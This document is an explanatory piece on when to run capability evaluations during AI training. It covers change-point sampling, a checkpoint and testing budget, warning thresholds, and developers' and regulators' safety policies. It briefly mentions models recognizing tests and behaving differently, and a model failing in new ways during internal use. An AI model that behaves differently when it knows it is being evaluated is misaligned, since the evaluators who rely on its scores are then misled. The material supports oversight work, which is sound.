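Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis (2009), in *Change-Point Estimation Under Adaptive Sampling*, worked out how much this helps when measurements are noisy. Their example is a system that serves queues of customers. The average wait jumps once the load passes about 80% of capacity, and each measurement requires a simulation of half a million customers. With a fixed budget of n measurements, their procedure for finding the jump has two stages:

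1. Spread a share λ of the measurements over the whole range, and find the jump position that fits them best. This uses n₁ = λn measurements.
2. Spend the rest within a distance of K × n₁^(−γ) on either side of that position, where K is a constant and γ is between 0 and 1. Then estimate the position again.

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with one stage and 1/n^(1+γ) with two. If γ is 0.5, doubling the budget reduces the error by a factor of 2.8 instead of 2. The gain comes from placing the remaining measurements in a window that narrows as the budget grows. A larger γ narrows the window further, but makes it more likely that an error in the first estimate will leave the jump outside the window.

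In a training run of 24,000 steps, a developer who runs 24 evenly spaced tests can place a capability's onset within 1,000 steps. If the developer instead runs 12 evenly spaced tests first, the onset interval is 2,000 steps, and 12 more tests inside it would narrow this to about 154 steps. If the developer saved a checkpoint only every 250 steps, the interval contains just seven untested checkpoints, so the second stage needs at most seven tests and can't narrow the onset to less than 250 steps. Bisection would need only three tests, but testing all seven checkpoints makes it easier to spot a wrong result.

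*Intelligent Sampling and Inference for Multiple Change Points* (Lu, Banerjee and Michailidis, 2017) covers long existing records with several changes, which is closer to a set of saved checkpoints. According to the paper, only the data near a change help to locate it. Once the first stage has found a change's rough position, tests elsewhere in the run do little to date it more precisely.

These advantages are less certain when the budget is small. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke (2025), in *Fixed-Budget Change Point Identification in Piecewise Constant Bandits*, note that the 2009 guarantees hold only as the number of measurements tends to infinity. They also found that the two-stage method is unstable when the change is close to either end of the range, because the first stage has few measurements on one side of the change. If a capability arises near the end of a run, the first stage might include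 only one test after it appears. One or two extra tests at the final checkpoint, with new questions, would help.

One proposed search can correct its own mistakes. At each stage, it measures both ends and the middle of the remaining interval, then keeps the half whose ends differ more. It also keeps measuring the two ends of the whole range. If these measurements suggest that the change lies outside the remaining interval, the search goes back to an earlier, wider one. To locate a change within 250 steps either way in a run of 24,000, the proposed formula calls for 24 stages with five measurements each, or at least 120 measurements. If each measurement were a full test, it would be simpler to test each of the 96 saved checkpoints once, which would also take fewer tests. The version that never goes back needs six stages of three measurements, or 18 in total.

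Both methods deal with a harder problem than most developers have, because they don't assume that anyone knows the score before or after the change. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke observe that a search is easier when it can compare every result with a known threshold, and developers can set one by fixing the pass mark in advance.

A two-stage plan can still miss a capability that appears and vanishes between two first-stage tests, because the developer has no reason to test that interval more closely.

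### A budget for one run

Consider again the invented run of 24,000 steps with fine-tuning after step 13,000. Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters and processes 2 million tokens per step, and the developer wants to find out when three capabilities appear. At two bytes per parameter, each saved copy of the model takes 16 gigabytes. The developer also saves the data required to restart training from step 13,000, in case a branched run is needed. With a common training algorithm, that data takes about another 12 bytes per parameter.

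| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copies, every 250 steps | 96 × 16 GB | 1,536 GB |
| Restart data for step 13,000 | 8 billion × 12 bytes | 96 GB |
| Regular tests, every 2,000 steps | 12 checkpoints × 3 capabilities | 36 tests |
| Tests at steps 13,000 and 13,250 | 2 checkpoints × 3 capabilities | 6 tests |
| Second-stage tests by bisection | Up to 3 for each capability | 9 tests |
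| Answers, with 400 questions per test | 51 × 400 | 20,400 answers |

If each answer is 500 tokens long, the model writes about 10 million tokens. The usual estimates are 2 operations per parameter for each token written and 6 for each token of training, so writing the answers takes about 1/14,000 of the computation used for training. Writing text uses hardware less efficiently than training does, but even if it were a hundred times less efficient, the tests would add less than 1%. The persona study used even less computation. Its models wrote fewer than 900,000 tokens across 17 OLMo 3 checkpoints and four traits, with 200 steered passages of at most 64 tokens for each combination of checkpoint and trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran all their experiments, except the scoring, on a single graphics processor.

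The number of different questions matters more than the number of answers. In the persona study, the 200 passages came from 20 prompts with 10 continuations each. Ten continuations of one prompt show how much the model's answers vary, but not whether another prompt would have given a different result. The budget above therefore assumes 400 different questions.

The next table shows what the developer loses by halving each part of the budget, if accuracy rises by 10 percentage points per 1,000 steps around the pass mark of 50%.

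| Saving | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Save every 500 steps instead of every 250 (768 GB) | Later tests can narrow an onset only to 500 steps instead of 250 |
| Test every 4,000 steps instead of every 2,000 | The chance of missing a capability that lasts 1,000 steps rises from 50% to 75%, and the average delay in detecting a lasting one rises from 1,000 to 2,000 steps |
| Ask 200 questions instead of 400 | The standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, or from about 250 to 350 steps of progress |
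| Test only at step 13,000, not at 13,250 | The order relative to fine-tuning stays clear, but fast effects are harder to date |

The interval between saved checkpoints should roughly match the timing error caused by the limited number of test questions. With 400 questions, random error alone can shift the apparent onset by about 250 steps, so saving checkpoints every 50 steps would add little without a larger test.

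A developer with a limited budget should cut the regular tests first, then the questions, and the saved checkpoints last, because tests and questions are much easier to add later than checkpoints. The developer can delete most of the checkpoints once the analysis is complete. Even the smallest budget should include the three tests at step 13,000.

### When results have to arrive during training

Developers can save checkpoints and test them later when the results are for a research record, which they can correct at any time. Tests that inform a safety decision have to be run before the decision is made, because a later test can't undo training or use that has already taken place.

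OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways while employees had limited access to it. The existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. It could have run the new evaluations on earlier checkpoints to find out when the behavior arose, but only after employees had used the model. Running the old evaluations more often wouldn't have helped, because they didn't cover these failures.

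When a decision depends on the result, the developer should also set the alarm threshold well below the dangerous score, to allow for growth between tests. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a score of 50%, and the score rises by at most 10 percentage points per 1,000 steps. The developer tests every 2,000 steps, and training continues for 500 steps before the results arrive. A model that scores just below the threshold on one test can gain 25 points before the next results arrive, so the threshold has to be 25% or lower, or about 20% after allowing for noise in a 400-question test. Testing every 1,000 steps would let the developer raise the threshold to about 30%, with fewer unnecessary stops.

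Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, used the same principle. It called for early-warning evaluations with a "safety buffer" to cover the time until the next round. The buffer works only if the score rises gradually. On tests such as MMLU, where Du and colleagues saw no improvement until the training loss fell to a certain level, an ordinary score might give no warning. Briefly fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, as Snell and colleagues did, could give earlier warning.

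Safety monitoring also needs a different rule for counting an onset. Waiting for a pass at two checkpoints in a row guards against false onsets in research, but it could let a dangerous capability grow for another 2,000 steps. It is safer to act on the first pass and immediately retest the same checkpoint with new questions.

Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed that developers run automated tests more and more often as a new model approaches the performance of the best existing one, for example by shortening the interval between tests exponentially after 10²² operations of training. They would stop the run if a score jumped unexpectedly. One way to shorten the intervals would be to test at 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% of the computation used for the previous leading model, and at short, equal intervals from then on.

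This schedule is the opposite of the persona study's because it serves a different purpose. Researchers who want to know when basic features form need early tests, while a developer worried about capabilities that no earlier model has had needs tests late in the run, when the new model is most likely to develop them. But Hillebrandt's stricter rule starts at 10²² operations, which is very early for a large model. By the usual estimate, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model passed that point after only 0.16% of its pre-training, so the rule would cover almost the whole run.

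The main objection to frequent evaluation is cost. Hillebrandt acknowledges that loss is easy and cheap to measure, while real capabilities are hard to test. The budget above suggests that cost is a weak objection to short automated tests, but a much stronger one to tests in which a model works for hours or experts judge the results. Hillebrandt hopes that loss will predict capabilities, so that developers can rely on it. Du and colleagues' results give this some support for exam-style questions, but Nghiem and colleagues' suggest that loss predicts misalignment poorly. A developer could instead run short tests often and reserve the expensive ones for boundaries between training stages and for checkpoints where a short test gives a worrying result.

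Frequent tests also produce more false alarms, and under this proposal each false alarm would stop the run. Hillebrandt suggests adjusting for the number of tests, but this makes each alarm harder to trigger and so loses some of the benefit of testing more often.

### Developers' and regulators' rules

Early safety policies tied evaluations to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The table shows how much of a run could pass between two evaluations if the second came at the end of the run.

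| Policy | Evaluation after each | Share of the run between the last two evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold increase | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold increase | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold increase | 83% |

Compute-based triggers limit how much more computation a model can receive without a test. They are a poor way to establish whether a capability existed before an intervention, because the tests fall between pre-training and fine-tuning only by coincidence. Fine-tuning also uses so little computation that it would rarely trigger a test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore added a second trigger of three months of fine-tuning progress, which Anthropic's 2024 policy changed to six months. A developer can complete several rounds of fine-tuning in that time, so a capability found at the next test could have come from any of them or from pre-training.

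In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compared developers' policies and found that they typically called for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. A test during training can show whether a capability appeared before fine-tuning only if developers run the test right before fine-tuning starts or it happens to detect the capability earlier.

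The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm and calls for evaluating models against them. These evaluations check whether a model has reached a dangerous level, which doesn't require knowing which stage of training took it there. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

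OpenAI's newer rules focus more on training itself. That August, OpenAI announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior "throughout all of training". It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale. Evidence collected before a run can serve as a boundary evaluation if it comes from the model that will start the run. Results from smaller models can't, because a larger model may already have capabilities that the smaller ones lack.

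In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, and is already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases. If the documentation included capability tests of the latest checkpoint, each decision to continue would produce a dated record of the model's capabilities, starting near the beginning of reinforcement learning.

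However, the proposal covers only the reinforcement learning part of training and doesn't apply to deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested, with thresholds that would block further progress. This also matters for dating when capabilities appear, because if a model starts to recognize tests partway through a run and behaves differently in them, its scores may change even though its capabilities haven't.

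By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. The stages are research, internal deployment and external deployment, and pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could all fall within the research stage. A review at the end of research can show that a capability was present before employees began to use the model. To find out whether the capability appeared before reinforcement learning, the developer would also need to have tested the model before that training began.

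European rules give developers more freedom over timing. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define trigger points for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. These triggers can be based on time, training computation or stage of development, among other things. A developer who chose the start of each training stage as a trigger would evaluate the model at every boundary between stages, while one who chose fixed dates might never do so.

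OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company intends to meet European and Californian requirements, covers models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and it must revise a report if further training after pre-training changes a model's capabilities. To detect such changes reliably, OpenAI would have to run the same tests, with the same elicitation, immediately before and after the further training.
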